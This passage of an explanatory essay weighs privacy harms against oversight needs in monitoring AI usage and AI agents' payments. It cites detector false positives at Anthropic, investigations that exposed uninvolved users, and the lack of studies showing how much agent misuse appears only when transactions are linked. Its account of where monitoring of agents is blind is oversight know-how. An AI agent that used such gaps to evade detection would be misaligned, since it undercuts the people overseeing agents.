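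A false alarm may cause a short delay or lead a bank to close someone's account. The BIS Innovation Hub warns that banks sometimes drop customers merely to reduce their own risk, and that being flagged can shut people out of the financial system. If an AI provider bans an operator by mistake, the operator could lose all its agents at once.

AI companies' automated checks also make mistakes. Clio helped Anthropic discover that its systems had flagged people discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons and job seekers asking for advice on their résumés. The job seekers were flagged because résumés contain personal information. Summarizing many conversations protected these innocent users by showing Anthropic that its detector was at fault.

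Investigations expose people who are not accused of anything. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, human investigators review worrying activity that the company's detection tools and other sources identify. While investigating distillation, they found that some Chinese AI companies had passed their customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling the customers. The requests contained names, email addresses, company data and working passwords. Anthropic also looked for dangerous biology in 30 days of activity associated with institutions in hostile states. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

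Anthropic nevertheless concludes that providers of advanced biological AI need to keep data and check who their users are, because the same question can serve a vaccine developer or a weapons programme. That argument is reasonable for a small number of dangerous subjects, but weaker for keeping everyone's conversations about restaurants and illnesses, especially since population summaries could show whether a subject needed closer attention.

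### Few studies of agents

None of this evidence directly shows how much an overseer of agents would lose if transactions could not be linked. Aurora simulated people and businesses. Hertha simulated consumers and left out business accounts, so it did not test a case like an operator buying $450,000 of software licences.

Honest agents may also trigger warning signs designed for people. Several of Hertha's, including round amounts, money that moves on quickly and repeated payments to the same party, would describe a purchasing agent fairly well, so a model trained on human spending might flag thousands of them. Training a model on agents would require confirmed cases of misuse, and the x402 records on Base don't identify which payments were fraudulent.

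The AI companies' reports include agents, but they describe only what investigators with extensive records saw. A better test would be to give one team the linked records of some agents and another team the same records without the links, then compare what they found. None of these studies did that, so the share of agents' misuse that shows only when transactions are linked is still unknown. The AI companies are in the best position to find out, because they already have the records and a list of confirmed cases.
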